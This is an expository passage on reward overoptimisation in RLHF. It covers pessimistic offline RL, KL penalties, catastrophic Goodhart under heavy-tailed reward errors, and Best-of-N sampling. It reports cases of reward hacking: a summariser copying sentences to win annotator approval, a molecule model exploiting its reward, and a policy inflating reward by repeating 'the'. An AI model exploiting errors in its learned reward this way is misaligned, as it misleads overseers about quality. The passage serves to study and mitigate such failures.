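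Their other experiments used neural networks on four games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, with 500,000 transitions per dataset. Here they could test only the proximal kind of pessimism. It matched imitation when the data came from a near-optimal policy and did somewhat better than imitation when the data were more varied. The naive method did well on exploratory data and badly on data from a near-optimal policy. Each result is the average of only three runs.

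### When people's comparisons supply the reward

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) extended pessimism to rewards learned from human preferences. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. In a language model, the features would be the network's output just before its last layer. The usual way of fitting a reward to comparisons, described earlier, is maximum likelihood.

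They constructed a small problem in which this fails. It has four options and three features, and the true weights are −1, 0.1 and 0.9. The dataset has n comparisons, of which n − 1 are between A and B and one is between B and C.

| Option | Features | True reward | Learned reward if B beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
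| D | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

C is better than B, but the Bradley-Terry model gives B a 27% chance of winning their only comparison. If B wins, no other data contradicts the result, so maximum likelihood sets the weight on the first feature to the largest value the problem allows. The last column shows the learned rewards in that case when n is large. The policy then picks A, which is worth 1 less than D.

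Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss is above 0.1 however many comparisons the dataset contains. This bound is conservative, and the actual expected loss for large n is about 0.27. More comparisons of A with B do not reduce it, because they contain no information about how either compares with C or D.

The pessimistic version starts from the same estimate but considers every set of weights that is reasonably consistent with the comparisons. It scores each policy by its lowest value under any of these weights. For a single choice, the score is the estimated reward minus a margin that is larger when the data contain less information about the relevant combination of features. The weight on the first feature depends on one comparison, so it could easily be negative, and A and B receive negative scores. C scores exactly 0. The reward of D is the weight on the second feature, which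 the comparisons of A with B determine to within a margin that shrinks like 1/√n. Once that margin is below 0.1, the method picks D and loses nothing.

The pessimistic method rejects the two options that appear most often in the data and picks D, which does not appear at all. D is safe because its only feature is the one that distinguishes A from B. When a reward model generalises, how often people have judged an option is a poor guide to how well its reward is known.

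The method needs a baseline because comparisons determine only differences in reward. The calculation above measured every option against C. Zhu and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, using the most common features in the data as the baseline. In their example that would be B, which takes part in every comparison. The data make it nearly certain that A is slightly better than B, but whether D is better than B depends on the single comparison with C. With B as the baseline, the pessimistic choice is A, and the loss is 1. This doesn't contradict their theorem, whose bound also depends on the baseline and stays large in this case.

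With a suitable baseline, the theorem limits the regret to a constant times √(d/n) times a coefficient that depends on how well the comparisons cover the best policy, where d is the number of features. Zhu and colleagues note that most work on fixed datasets, including *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021), assumes a limit on this kind of coefficient. They also prove that, for a given limit on the coefficient, no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

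### The case for greedy and optimistic rules

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, questioned whether such results show that pessimism is the best approach. They were responding to Buckman and colleagues and to *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020), which in their reading both claim that pessimistic methods are an optimal choice. They studied the simplest version of the problem, with k options, rewards averaging between 0 and 1, and nᵢ noisy observations of option i. Each rule they considered picks the option with the highest value of

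average observed reward + α/√nᵢ

The rule is pessimistic if α is negative, greedy if it is 0 and optimistic if it is positive. They proved that, for any α between −β and β, where β = √(2 ln(k/δ)) and δ is a small error probability, the regret is at most

12 × √( ln(k/δ) / smallest nᵢ )

They also proved that no rule can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case, so by this standard optimism is as good as pessimism.

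An example with two options shows why. Suppose we know from the data that one option is worth 0.5, but have only a single uninformative observation of the other, which could be worth 0 or 1. A pessimist keeps the known option and loses 0.5 if the other is worth 1, while an optimist switches and loses 0.5 if the other is worth 0, so their worst cases are equally bad. Xiao and colleagues also prove that any rule that is optimal in one environment will have far more regret in some other environment than the best rule there.

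The three rules do succeed under different conditions:

| Rule | What the dataset needs many observations of |
|---|---|
| Pessimistic | At least one good option |
| Optimistic | Every option worse than some good one |
| Greedy | A good option and every option worse than it |

A pessimistic rule therefore has the easiest condition to meet. Xiao and colleagues calculated how often this matters if the well-observed options are a random subset. If five of ten options are well observed, there are 252 possible subsets, and the pessimistic rule has a smaller regret limit than the optimistic one in at least 251 of them. The exception is when the data cover exactly the five worst options. A smaller limit does not guarantee smaller regret. In simulations with 100 options, the pessimistic rule did best when the data policy favoured a good option, and the optimistic rule did best when it had neglected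 the good ones.

Pessimism also does better if, as Xiao and colleagues propose, we judge a rule's regret relative to how hard it is to estimate the best option's value from the data. A rule is then excused for missing the best option if the dataset hardly covers it, but if the dataset covers it well, the rule is expected to find something nearly as good, which pessimism does and greedy choice may not. In the four-option problem, for example, maximum likelihood still does worse even though the comparisons cover D well.

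This standard favours pessimism by design, and whether it is the right one depends on what the unexplored options are like. An optimistic rule works well when the data policy has tried the bad options and ignored the good ones. The opposite is usually true of a language model's reference policy, which has learned from human writing. Nearly all of the responses it would almost never give are nonsense, so it is reasonable to assume that a high score for an unfamiliar response is probably a mistake.

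### Estimating uncertainty in a neural network

All of these guarantees assume that the designer can bound the error in the estimate for each option. In a small grid, where each state has its own estimate, the designer can do this by counting observations. Counting doesn't work for a neural network because its estimates are not separate, and Buckman and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody knew how to calculate a valid bound for one. Zhu and colleagues note that their method may not be directly usable when the reward model is a neural network. When the reward is not linear in its parameters, their bound on the estimation error includes a term that doesn't shrink with more data.

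A common substitute is an ensemble. The designer trains several models from different random starting points or on different samples of the data, and treats their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. The pessimistic score is the lowest of the models' scores, or their average minus a multiple of their standard deviation. Buckman and colleagues mention two methods from 2020 that used ensembles in this way for models of the environment, but object that the technique has no good theoretical basis.

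Ensembles protect against errors that differ between models. If one model out of five scores a response 1 point too high and the others score it correctly, taking the lowest score removes the overestimate. Ensembles don't help if all five models make the same mistake, which is likely when the models have the same design and training data.

The earlier example of answer length shows how large the problem can be. Suppose the true reward rises by 1 point for every 100 words up to 300 words, then falls at the same rate. The designer has 10,000 labels for answers of up to 200 words, each with a random error of 1 point, and fits straight lines to different random samples of these labels. For a 1,000-word answer, every line predicts a reward of about 10, with a standard deviation of about 0.16 between predictions, but the true reward is −4. Subtracting five standard deviations lowers the score to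 9.2, so the policy would still write very long answers. The lines agree because the data determine their slope precisely, and the error comes from assuming that the reward is a straight line. A confidence limit derived from the same assumption would be just as misleading.

Disagreement between reward models also helped little in choosing which clips to label in the experiments described earlier. That evidence is indirect, since a measure that is poor for this purpose could still be useful as a penalty.

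Given these difficulties, Buckman and colleagues concluded that proximal methods were the only theoretically justified methods that designers could use with neural networks, even though their analysis showed that proximal methods were inferior. Zhu and colleagues similarly describe the usual practice of keeping a language model close to its original policy as a way to introduce pessimism. A penalty based on the coverage coefficient, or equivalently on the chi-squared divergence, is another form of pessimism that needs no separate estimate of uncertainty.

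### Good options forgone

A pessimistic method passes over good options when the data contain too little evidence for them. In the problem with 1,000 actions, suppose the well-tried action succeeded only half of the time and another action always succeeded. With the same 95% limits, the pessimistic rule would switch to the better action only after about 20 trials of it, all successful, and a fixed dataset with one trial of each action doesn't contain that many.

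In the MinAtar game Freeway, for example, the pessimistic method barely improved on imitation, while the naive method was close to optimal when the data policy was moderately random.

Pessimism can forgo particularly large gains when the penalty guards against every true reward that might be compatible with the learned one. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post about a 2024 conference paper of the same name, describes a rule of this kind for deciding when to stop training. It treats rewards as vectors with one entry for each state and action, and assumes that the angle between the learned reward and the true one is below a known limit. Training stops as soon as a further step could lower the return under at least one reward within that angle, because the designer could then no longer be sure that the true reward had not begun to fall.

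The post acknowledges that stopping so early can lose "quite a lot of reward", and recommends the rule for cases where avoiding a decline matters much more than performance. A commenter suspected that the rule would stop training too early to be useful. For example, in a game where the character must run to the right, early progress also makes the character more likely to fall into a pit, so a reward for falling into pits would rise at first. Learning to jump over the pit would lower that reward, so the rule might stop training before the character learns to pass the first obstacle. Another commenter replied that a limit on the angle excludes rewards so different from the learned one.

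The designer still has to know the angle, and one of the researchers conceded in the discussion that such quantities are hard to estimate. The angle also weights all states and actions equally, including those that the training data rarely cover. A learned reward can be accurate on the training distribution and still be at a wide angle to the true reward, in which case the rule permits very little training.

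## The KL penalty and the errors it does not stop, 2017 to 2024

Designers who train language models rarely calculate how uncertain a learned reward is. Instead, they usually subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. The penalty discourages responses that the reference policy rarely produces, but how well it protects against reward errors depends on how large the errors are and how rare the misscored responses are under the reference policy.

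### From melodies to language models

The penalty comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent is penalized for departing from a given policy. In *Sequence Tutor* (2016, published in conference proceedings in 2017), Jaques, Gu and colleagues applied the penalty to networks already trained on data. They wanted to improve such a network with hand-written rewards, but warned that these rewards often "cannot be fully trusted". They used the penalty to keep the network close to the original and so preserve what the rewards left out.

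Researchers first trained a network on 30,000 songs, then rewarded it for following rules of composition. The share of notes in overly repetitive passages fell from 63% to almost zero, and listeners preferred the new melodies. Another network, trained on the rules alone, drifted so far from the original that the original gave its notes an average probability of about 0.026, roughly what notes chosen at random from the 38 options would get.

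A second experiment, on molecules written as strings of letters, showed a limit of the method. The model could exploit the reward by writing "N" repeatedly or by producing a long chain of carbon atoms, so the researchers added penalties for both. The final model produced more valid molecules, but their average score for resemblance to drugs fell from 0.68 to 0.42, even though this score was part of the reward. Simple molecules with a lot of carbon scored well on the other measures. The original network already gave carbon a high probability, and a penalty for moving away from that network does little to discourage outputs that were already likely under it.

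Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used the penalty with rewards learned from people's choices. They trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters to continue stories in a given style and to summarise texts. If π is the current policy and π₀ the reference policy, each response y received

r(y) − β × ln( π(y) / π₀(y) )

where r is the learned reward. Averaged over the policy's responses, the second term is β times the KL divergence. Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for it. It keeps the responses varied, and it keeps the policy close to the range where the learned reward is valid. In the story tasks it also kept the text coherent, because annotators judged only the style.

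Runs with the same β sometimes ended at very different KL divergences, so in some experiments the researchers set a target divergence and adjusted β automatically, by up to 2% per update. The targets were 6 and 10 for the two story tasks. For summaries, they fixed β at 0.1 or 0.03.

The penalty did not stop the model from exploiting the annotators' habits. After training on 60,000 labels, the summarisation model copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Annotators preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that annotators were mainly checking for copying, which is quick to do, and took the result as a sign that the labels did not measure the quality they intended.

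### The policy that the penalty favours

The best policy under the penalised reward has a simple formula:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

Z is the sum of π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove that this policy is the best, take logarithms and solve for the learned reward, which gives r(y) = β × ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β × ln Z. Substituting this into the objective of any policy π gives

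average learned reward − β × KL(π, π₀) = β × ln Z − β × KL(π, π*)

The first term on the right does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so π* is the unique maximum.

*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out that the ratio of any two outputs' probabilities is therefore their ratio under the reference policy multiplied by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in their learned rewards. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their rewards to have a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. With this scaling and β = 0.1, if one response scores one standard deviation higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by about 22,000. At β = 0.03, the factor is about 3 × 10¹⁴.

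In the example with 101 states, where the learned reward is 1 too high in one rare state, the formula gives these policies:

| β | Common state | Overestimated state | Learned return | True return | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.4% | 0.02% | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 99.8% | 0.12% | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.009 |
| 0.1 | 98.5% | 1.5% | 0.507 | 0.493 | 0.07 |
| 0.05 | 31% | 69% | 0.845 | 0.155 | 5.7 |

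The reference policy has a true return of 0.495, so a strong penalty allows a small improvement. At β = 0.1 the policy is slightly worse than the reference, and at 0.05 it is much worse. The two states become equally likely when β is about 0.054, which is the difference in their learned rewards divided by the logarithm of the ratio of their reference probabilities, or (1 − 0.5)/ln(0.99/0.0001).

A designer cannot tell in advance where this threshold lies, because it depends on the size and rarity of an overestimate that nobody has noticed. If the rare state really were worth 1, a β of 0.05 would be a good choice. Rarity also gives limited protection, since the threshold would fall only from 0.054 to 0.036 if the reference policy visited the overestimated state a hundred times less often.

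Setting a target for the KL divergence avoids the sudden jump, but the policy still exploits the reward error. In the example, the best policy with a divergence of 1 visits the overestimated state 15% of the time. With a divergence of 6, one of the targets Ziegler and colleagues used, the figure is 72%.

Even so, some KL penalty is usually much better than none. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that policies trained on an ordinary learned reward performed much better with the penalty than without it. The penalty was unnecessary when the researchers first made the reward model pessimistic.

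Training also may not reach the policy in the formula. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best possible reward by reweighting a large sample of responses, and found that their policies were well short of it after two million training episodes. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) examined periodically replacing the reference policy with the current one. Each stage multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so k stages should end at the same policy as a single stage with a penalty of β/k. In the example, two stages at β = 0.1 would raise the probability of the overestimated state from 1.5% to 69%. In the experiments, the learned reward roughly matched what this equivalence predicts, but the true reward was significantly higher with repeated stages. The researchers attribute the difference to how training proceeds, which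 the formula does not describe.

### How much overestimation a given divergence allows

The same identity limits how far the learned reward can overrate a policy. Put the reward error in the place of the learned reward, and any positive number b in the place of β. Since KL(π, π*) is never negative, it follows that

average error under π ≤ b × KL(π, π₀) + b × ln( average of exp(error/b) under π₀ )

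This holds for every b, so one can choose the value that gives the lowest limit. The average inside the logarithm is called an exponential moment. If the errors under the reference policy are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the exponential moment is exp(σ²/(2b²)), and the best choice of b gives

average error under π ≤ σ × √(2 × KL)

A KL divergence of 2 then allows an overestimate of at most two standard deviations, and a divergence of 50 allows ten. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved a limit of this form on the gain in reward itself. The limit holds when the reward is sub-Gaussian under the reference policy, meaning that its extreme values are no more common than those of some normal distribution. He also converted the limits on the learned reward into limits on the true reward, which are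 lower because of overestimation.

For the policy that maximises the penalised reward, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) replaces the upper limit with an exact result. The gain in learned reward equals β times the sum of two KL divergences, one from the reference policy to the new policy and one in the other direction. This follows from the expression for r(y) above. In the example at β = 0.1, the divergences are 0.069 and 0.054, so the gain is 0.012. This gain includes any part of the learned reward that is an error.

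The limit on overestimation depends on the whole distribution of errors, so the root-mean-square error is not enough to calculate it. In the example, that error is 0.01, and a policy that always visits the overestimated state has a KL divergence of ln 10,000, or 9.2. The formula for normal errors gives a limit of 0.043, but the actual overestimate is 1. The exponential moment gives the right answer here because it includes the rare state. At b = 0.05 it is about 48,500, almost all of it from a state that the reference policy visits once in 10,000 times. A designer whose sample missed that state would estimate the moment as 1 and conclude that there was no danger.

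If the error's distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x, the exponential moment is infinite for every b. The factor exp(error/b) grows faster than the probability falls, so the inequality places no limit on the overestimate.

### Large learned rewards at almost no cost

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that heavy tails are a real problem, not just a gap in the proof. In their first theorem, they proved that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy has an arbitrarily high average learned reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from it.

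To construct this policy, choose a high threshold t and a number c. Increase the probability of all responses with a learned reward above t, keeping their proportions the same, until they have a total probability of c/t. Reduce the probabilities of all other responses in proportion. The favoured responses each score more than t, so together they add at least c to the average. The KL divergence is at most about

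(c/t) × ln( 1 / probability of exceeding t under π₀ )

If the learned reward is heavy-tailed, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the product shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises. Suppose the probability that the learned reward exceeds x is 1/x³, for any x above 1, and set c to 10:

| Threshold t | Probability above t, reference policy | Probability above t, new policy | KL divergence |
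|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00001 | 0.0003 |

The average learned reward rises by about 15 in every row. In the last row, the policy differs from the reference policy in one response out of 100,000. If the reward were normally distributed, the logarithm would grow like t²/2, and the same construction would require a larger KL divergence as the threshold rose.

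A further theorem extends this result to language models, which assign probabilities to tokens rather than whole responses. The construction multiplies each response's probability by a factor that depends only on its learned reward. Some set of token probabilities produces exactly the resulting distribution, because the text so far determines the state and the reward depends only on the finished text.

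If the true reward is light-tailed, its exponential moment limits how much it can change, so it can hardly change when the KL divergence is close to zero. All of the gain in learned reward is then error. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The result holds regardless of how the errors relate to the true reward. It also holds if the KL penalty is on the occupancy measure instead of on actions.

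Later work suggests that the choice of divergence matters. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that limiting the Rényi divergence, which penalises extreme probability ratios more heavily than KL divergence does, prevents unlimited inflation for some heavy-tailed rewards. The proof covers sub-Weibull tails, which can shrink more slowly than an exponential but faster than a power of x such as the 1/x³ in the table.

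### Light-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward of the best policy rises without limit as β approaches zero.

The formula for that policy explains why. The learned reward is the sum of the true reward and the error, so

exp( learned reward/β ) = exp( true reward/β ) × exp( error/β )

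If the true reward and the error are independent under the reference policy, they remain independent after the reweighting, so the policy has the same distribution of true reward as it would with a perfect reward model and the same β. The error does, however, increase the KL divergence. If the true reward and the error are both normal with a standard deviation of 1 and β is 0.2, the average true reward rises by 5 at a divergence of 25, compared with 12.5 for a perfect reward model.

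The theorem requires a stricter condition than the paper's definition of "light-tailed", which includes exponential distributions. If the errors follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, Z is infinite for every β of 1 or less and no best policy exists. Because the theorem lets β approach zero, the tails must shrink faster than every exponential, as those of a normal distribution do.

Independence is a stronger assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say it seems to fail in practice. Gao and colleagues had seen the true reward fall as optimisation continued, which cannot happen if the errors are independent and light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the responses with the largest errors also tend to have features people dislike.

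The paper gives an example in which unbiased errors aren't enough. The true reward is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. When it lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and otherwise there is no error. Very high learned rewards then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large errors. As one selects for higher learned rewards, the average true reward approaches 1, not 0 as the paper says, because the better of these mediocre responses need smaller errors to reach a high score. The average never rises above 1, although some responses are much better.

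### Tests on two reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested whether two real reward models have heavy tails, one based on Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters and the other Starling 7B-alpha with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat, a more realistic reference policy.

The Pythia scores on random tokens looked approximately normal, as did the Starling scores on Llama's texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to interpret because one outlier could indicate a heavy tail, but the researchers considered them consistent with a light one. The tests measured the distribution of the learned reward rather than of its error, because the true reward was unknown. A heavy tail in the error would be missing from the learned reward only if a heavy tail in the true reward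 cancelled it out, which the researchers consider unlikely.

A sample of 16,000 texts also provides little information about responses much rarer than one in 16,000, and the policies in the theorem exploit far rarer ones. The researchers therefore used an automated search to find token sequences with high Starling scores. The best scored 2.24, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340, which is an average probability of about one in 24,000 for each of its 133 tokens.

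Suppose a policy produces that text 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama. Its KL divergence is 0.01 × (1,339.70 + ln 0.01), or 13.35, although the paper prints the formula with a sign reversed. The paper gives the gain in learned reward as 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329) = 0.02571, but that expression equals 0.019. The printed answer would be right if Llama's average score were −0.3329, so the paper may be missing a minus sign.

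Both figures are tiny for such a large divergence. A policy that kept only the highest-scoring 1.6 in a million of Llama's texts would have the same divergence, and its average score would be nearly five standard deviations higher than Llama's if the scores are normally distributed. The search therefore found no sign of catastrophic Goodhart in Starling. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger search might find some, since there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

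They then created the problem deliberately by treating a reward model based on Pythia 1B as the true reward and adding a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. They trained a language model on the sum, with a penalty that adjusted itself to keep the KL divergence near a target of 0.5. Midway through training, the text was reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later, the learned reward passed one billion, and the responses contained "the" very many times. This shows that ordinary training can find such an exploit when one exists. However, the error was artificial, and limiting the size of each reward would have prevented the result.

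The same failure can also occur without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues proved that if responses are selected because their learned reward exceeds a threshold, and the errors are independent of the true reward and have sufficiently heavier tails, the gain in true reward falls to zero as the threshold rises. In simulations of best-of-N sampling, the true reward kept rising when the errors were normal, but with most of the heavy-tailed errors it peaked at around 100 to 1,000 samples and then declined.

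### Bounded rewards and other replies

One objection is that the theorem cannot strictly apply to a real language model. A model with a limited context length has a finite number of possible inputs, so its rewards have a maximum and cannot be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues accept this but argue that a reward can still behave as if heavy-tailed over the range that matters.

A maximum on the learned reward helps more when it is lower. If all learned rewards lie within a range of width B, the exponential-moment bound implies that their average can rise by at most B × √(KL/2). With rewards between 0 and 1 and a KL divergence of 0.02, the rise is at most 0.1. If the range is a billion wide, the bound is too loose to be useful. Even a narrow range does not prevent ordinary overoptimisation at larger divergences. In the example with 101 states, all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the policy at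 β = 0.05 still loses most of its true return.

Designers can also bound a reward by clipping it, but this may introduce new errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and clipping would give the agent the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one. The bound also has to apply to each reward. If the designer only caps the average reward's contribution to the objective, the policy can reach that cap through a few extreme responses and otherwise behave like the reference policy.

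A second reply is that policies other than the bad ones also score well. When the learned reward is heavy-tailed, many different sequences of policies raise the penalised objective without limit. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that training would increase both the learned reward and the KL divergence, in which case the true reward might also rise. Holding the divergence at a fixed target removes that possibility. They expect the policy would then make its rare exploits more extreme at the expense of its other responses, though their argument is informal.

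Researchers might also notice the exploit. A commenter on the forum post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an early version of the paper, argued that a policy could learn to produce extreme responses only if some occurred during training, where their enormous rewards would make them easy to spot. The post had said that it could be impossible to tell such a policy from the reference policy by watching it. The author then changed "impossible" to "difficult" and said that the main worry was future training methods that might find such responses without ever producing them where researchers could see them.

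### A different reference policy and training distribution

The KL penalty measures distance from the reference policy. Because the reliability of a learned reward depends on the data used to fit it, this distance indicates reliability only if that data came from the reference policy.

Suppose a tenth of the reference policy's answers use bulleted lists, but the reward model was trained on data from another project, in which only one labelled answer in 10,000 used them. If the reward model scores every answer with a list 1 point too high, the reference policy's average score is 0.1 too high at a KL divergence of zero. Raising the share of lists to one half increases the overestimate to 0.5 and the divergence to only 0.51. If lists had been as rare under the reference policy as in the labelled data, raising their share to one half would have increased the divergence to 3.9.

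Tang and colleagues proved a bound that depends on the coverage of the reward's training distribution. The KL penalty cancels out of the calculation because it is the same for the learned and true rewards. Their paper uses one symbol for both the reference policy and the source of the labelled responses, although it allows that source to be a mixture of policies. If a designer fits the reward to responses from a mixture and penalises distance from only one of its components, the penalty and the bound involve different distributions. Changing the prompts creates a similar mismatch, because the penalty compares the trained policy with the reference policy on the current prompts and stays at zero if the policy has not changed.

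The mismatch can also make the penalty too strict. When Ziegler and colleagues collected labels throughout training, the reward model learned from the current policy's responses, but the penalty still measured distance from the original model, so it discouraged some responses that people had just labeled. The new labels seemed to help with summaries of Reddit posts, where annotators preferred the resulting model 64% of the time over one trained on old labels (the paper's introduction gives 71%). They made almost no difference in the story tasks.

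Tang and colleagues also analyse a common shortcut in computing the penalty. A few responses can have extremely large log-ratios, which makes training unstable, so designers often clip the log-ratio to lie between −τ and τ. This reduces the noise, but once a response is more than exp(τ) times as likely under the trained policy as under the reference policy, making it even more likely does not increase the penalty for that response.

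Clipping can have a large effect. In the example with 101 states, the exact penalty at β = 0.1 limits visits to the overestimated state to 1.5% of the time. If the designer clips the log-ratio at 5, the policy that maximises the clipped objective visits that state 64% of the time. Its log-ratio there is 8.8, but clipping reduces this to 5 in the penalty.

Tang and colleagues show that the resulting error in the objective is at most β times the average amount by which log-ratios exceed the threshold τ. Collecting more responses does not reduce this error. To balance it against noise, they recommend setting τ so that a certain fraction of the policy's responses exceeds it, which shrinks as the sample grows. For 10,000 prompts with four responses each and 95% confidence, the fraction is about 4%. In the example, 64% of the policy's responses exceed the threshold, so under this rule the threshold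 should be higher.

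## Choosing the best of many samples, 2022 to 2026

Best-of-N sampling, which Gao and colleagues compared with reinforcement learning, draws N responses and picks the one with the highest learned reward, without training the policy. Only N controls how hard the procedure optimises, so one can follow the optimizer's curse as samples are added one at a time.

### The rare-state example, draw by draw

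In the example with 101 states, Best-of-N picks the overestimated state whenever at least one draw lands there, because no other state has a learned reward of 1. Otherwise it picks the common state, unless every draw landed in a correctly scored rare state. The probability that no draw lands in the overestimated state is 0.9999ᴺ, and the probability that all of them land in the other rare states is 0.0099ᴺ. Since the common state is worth 0.5 and the rare ones nothing,

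average true reward = 0.5 × (0.9999ᴺ − 0.0099ᴺ)

| Draws N | Picks the overestimated state | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.4951 | 0.4950 |
| 2 | 0.02% | 0.5001 | 0.4999 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.5050 | 0.4950 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.5476 | 0.4524 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.8161 | 0.1839 |

The second draw helps because it almost eliminates the 1% chance of ending up in a worthless rare state. After that, more draws only make the overestimated state more likely. The true reward rises and then falls, as in the curves of Gao and colleagues, but it falls so slowly at first that a designer who tried values of N up to 100 would see almost no decline.

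### Two opposite effects of N

Huang and colleagues worked out how the regret depends on N in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. Let ε be the average error of the learned reward on the reference policy's responses to a given prompt, and C the coverage coefficient of the comparison policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and N is large enough compared with C, then, leaving out constant factors and a logarithm,

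regret ≤ C/N + √(N × ε²)

The C/N term is the loss from not drawing a good enough response. On average, the comparison policy makes its responses C times as likely as the reference policy does, so at most a fraction C/M of them are more than M times as likely. The rest can be imitated with roughly M draws from the reference policy, by accepting some and rejecting others. With N draws, the imitation therefore misses about C/N of the comparison policy's responses. Best-of-N picks the response with the highest learned reward from the same draws, so its learned reward is at least as high as the imitation's.

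The other term is the loss caused by reward errors. Best-of-N can only choose a response that is among the N draws, so it makes no response more than N times as likely as in a single draw. Its own coverage coefficient is therefore at most N, and the coverage bound limits the overestimate to √N × ε.

With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the two terms are:

| Draws N | C/N | √N × ε | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
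| 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 1.00 |

Setting N to (C/ε)^(2/3), here 100, makes the terms equal and is close to the best choice. The regret bound is then proportional to ε^(2/3), so it shrinks more slowly than the lower limit described earlier for all sampling methods, which is proportional to ε. Making the reward model 1,000 times as accurate would make the regret bound for Best-of-N only 100 times smaller.

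Huang and colleagues proved that a sharper analysis would not remove this gap. For any N, there is a case with a small coverage coefficient where the regret is about √N × ε, and another where it is about ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. If N is small, no algorithm sees enough responses to match the comparison policy, and if N is large, reward errors dominate. Because the difficult case can differ for each N, the theorem only rules out choosing a reliably good N from C and ε alone. Someone who can check true rewards on the task may still find an N that works well.

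Best-of-N has a better guarantee when the worst probability ratio, and not just the average one, is small. If C∞ is the comparison policy's worst ratio, the bound becomes roughly

regret ≤ exp(−N/C∞) + √(N × ε²)

The chance of missing a good response now falls exponentially with N, so the designer can stop much sooner. The best N is about C∞ × ln(1/ε), and the regret is proportional to ε, up to a logarithmic factor. With C∞ = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is 46 draws, which give a total of 0.08. In the rare-state example C∞ is 1.01, so the formula gives about five draws, which earn a true reward of 0.4998.

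### Inference-time pessimism

Best-of-N uses N both to search for good responses and to limit the damage from reward errors. Huang and colleagues proposed an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism that gives the second job to a separate parameter, β. It imitates the policy that maximises the learned reward minus a chi-squared penalty of strength β. That policy multiplies the reference probability of each response y by the weight

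w(y) = max( 0, (learned reward of y − λ)/β )

The constant λ makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Responses that score below λ are never returned, and the weight on those above it rises linearly with their score.

The algorithm has to estimate λ because it cannot list every possible response. It draws N responses and finds the λ at which their weights average 1. It first sorts the scores and calculates λ as if every response had a positive weight. If the lowest score is below λ, it drops that response and calculates again. With four responses that score 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, and β = 0.2, the algorithm drops the lowest two and finds λ = 0.3. The other two have weights of 0.5 and 3.5, so the average over all four is 1.

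The algorithm then uses rejection sampling. It goes through a set of draws from the reference policy, accepts each with probability w(y)/M, and returns the first one it accepts. M is the weight of a response with the highest possible reward. If that reward is 1, M is 3.5 in this example, so the algorithm always accepts a response that scores 1 and accepts one that scores 0.4 one time in seven. If the four responses are equally common, it returns the higher-scoring of these two 87.5% of the time, while Best-of-N would return it whenever it was drawn. If the algorithm rejects every draw, it returns one more draw without checking its score.

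No response can become more than M times as likely, and M is at most 1/β + 1 for rewards between 0 and 1. This limit doesn't depend on N. Drawing more samples makes the estimate of λ more accurate and makes it less likely that all of them are rejected, but it doesn't move the target policy any further towards high scores. About 1/β draws are enough, up to a logarithmic factor. Rejection sampling for the policy favoured by a KL penalty can need around exp(1/β) draws, which is about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

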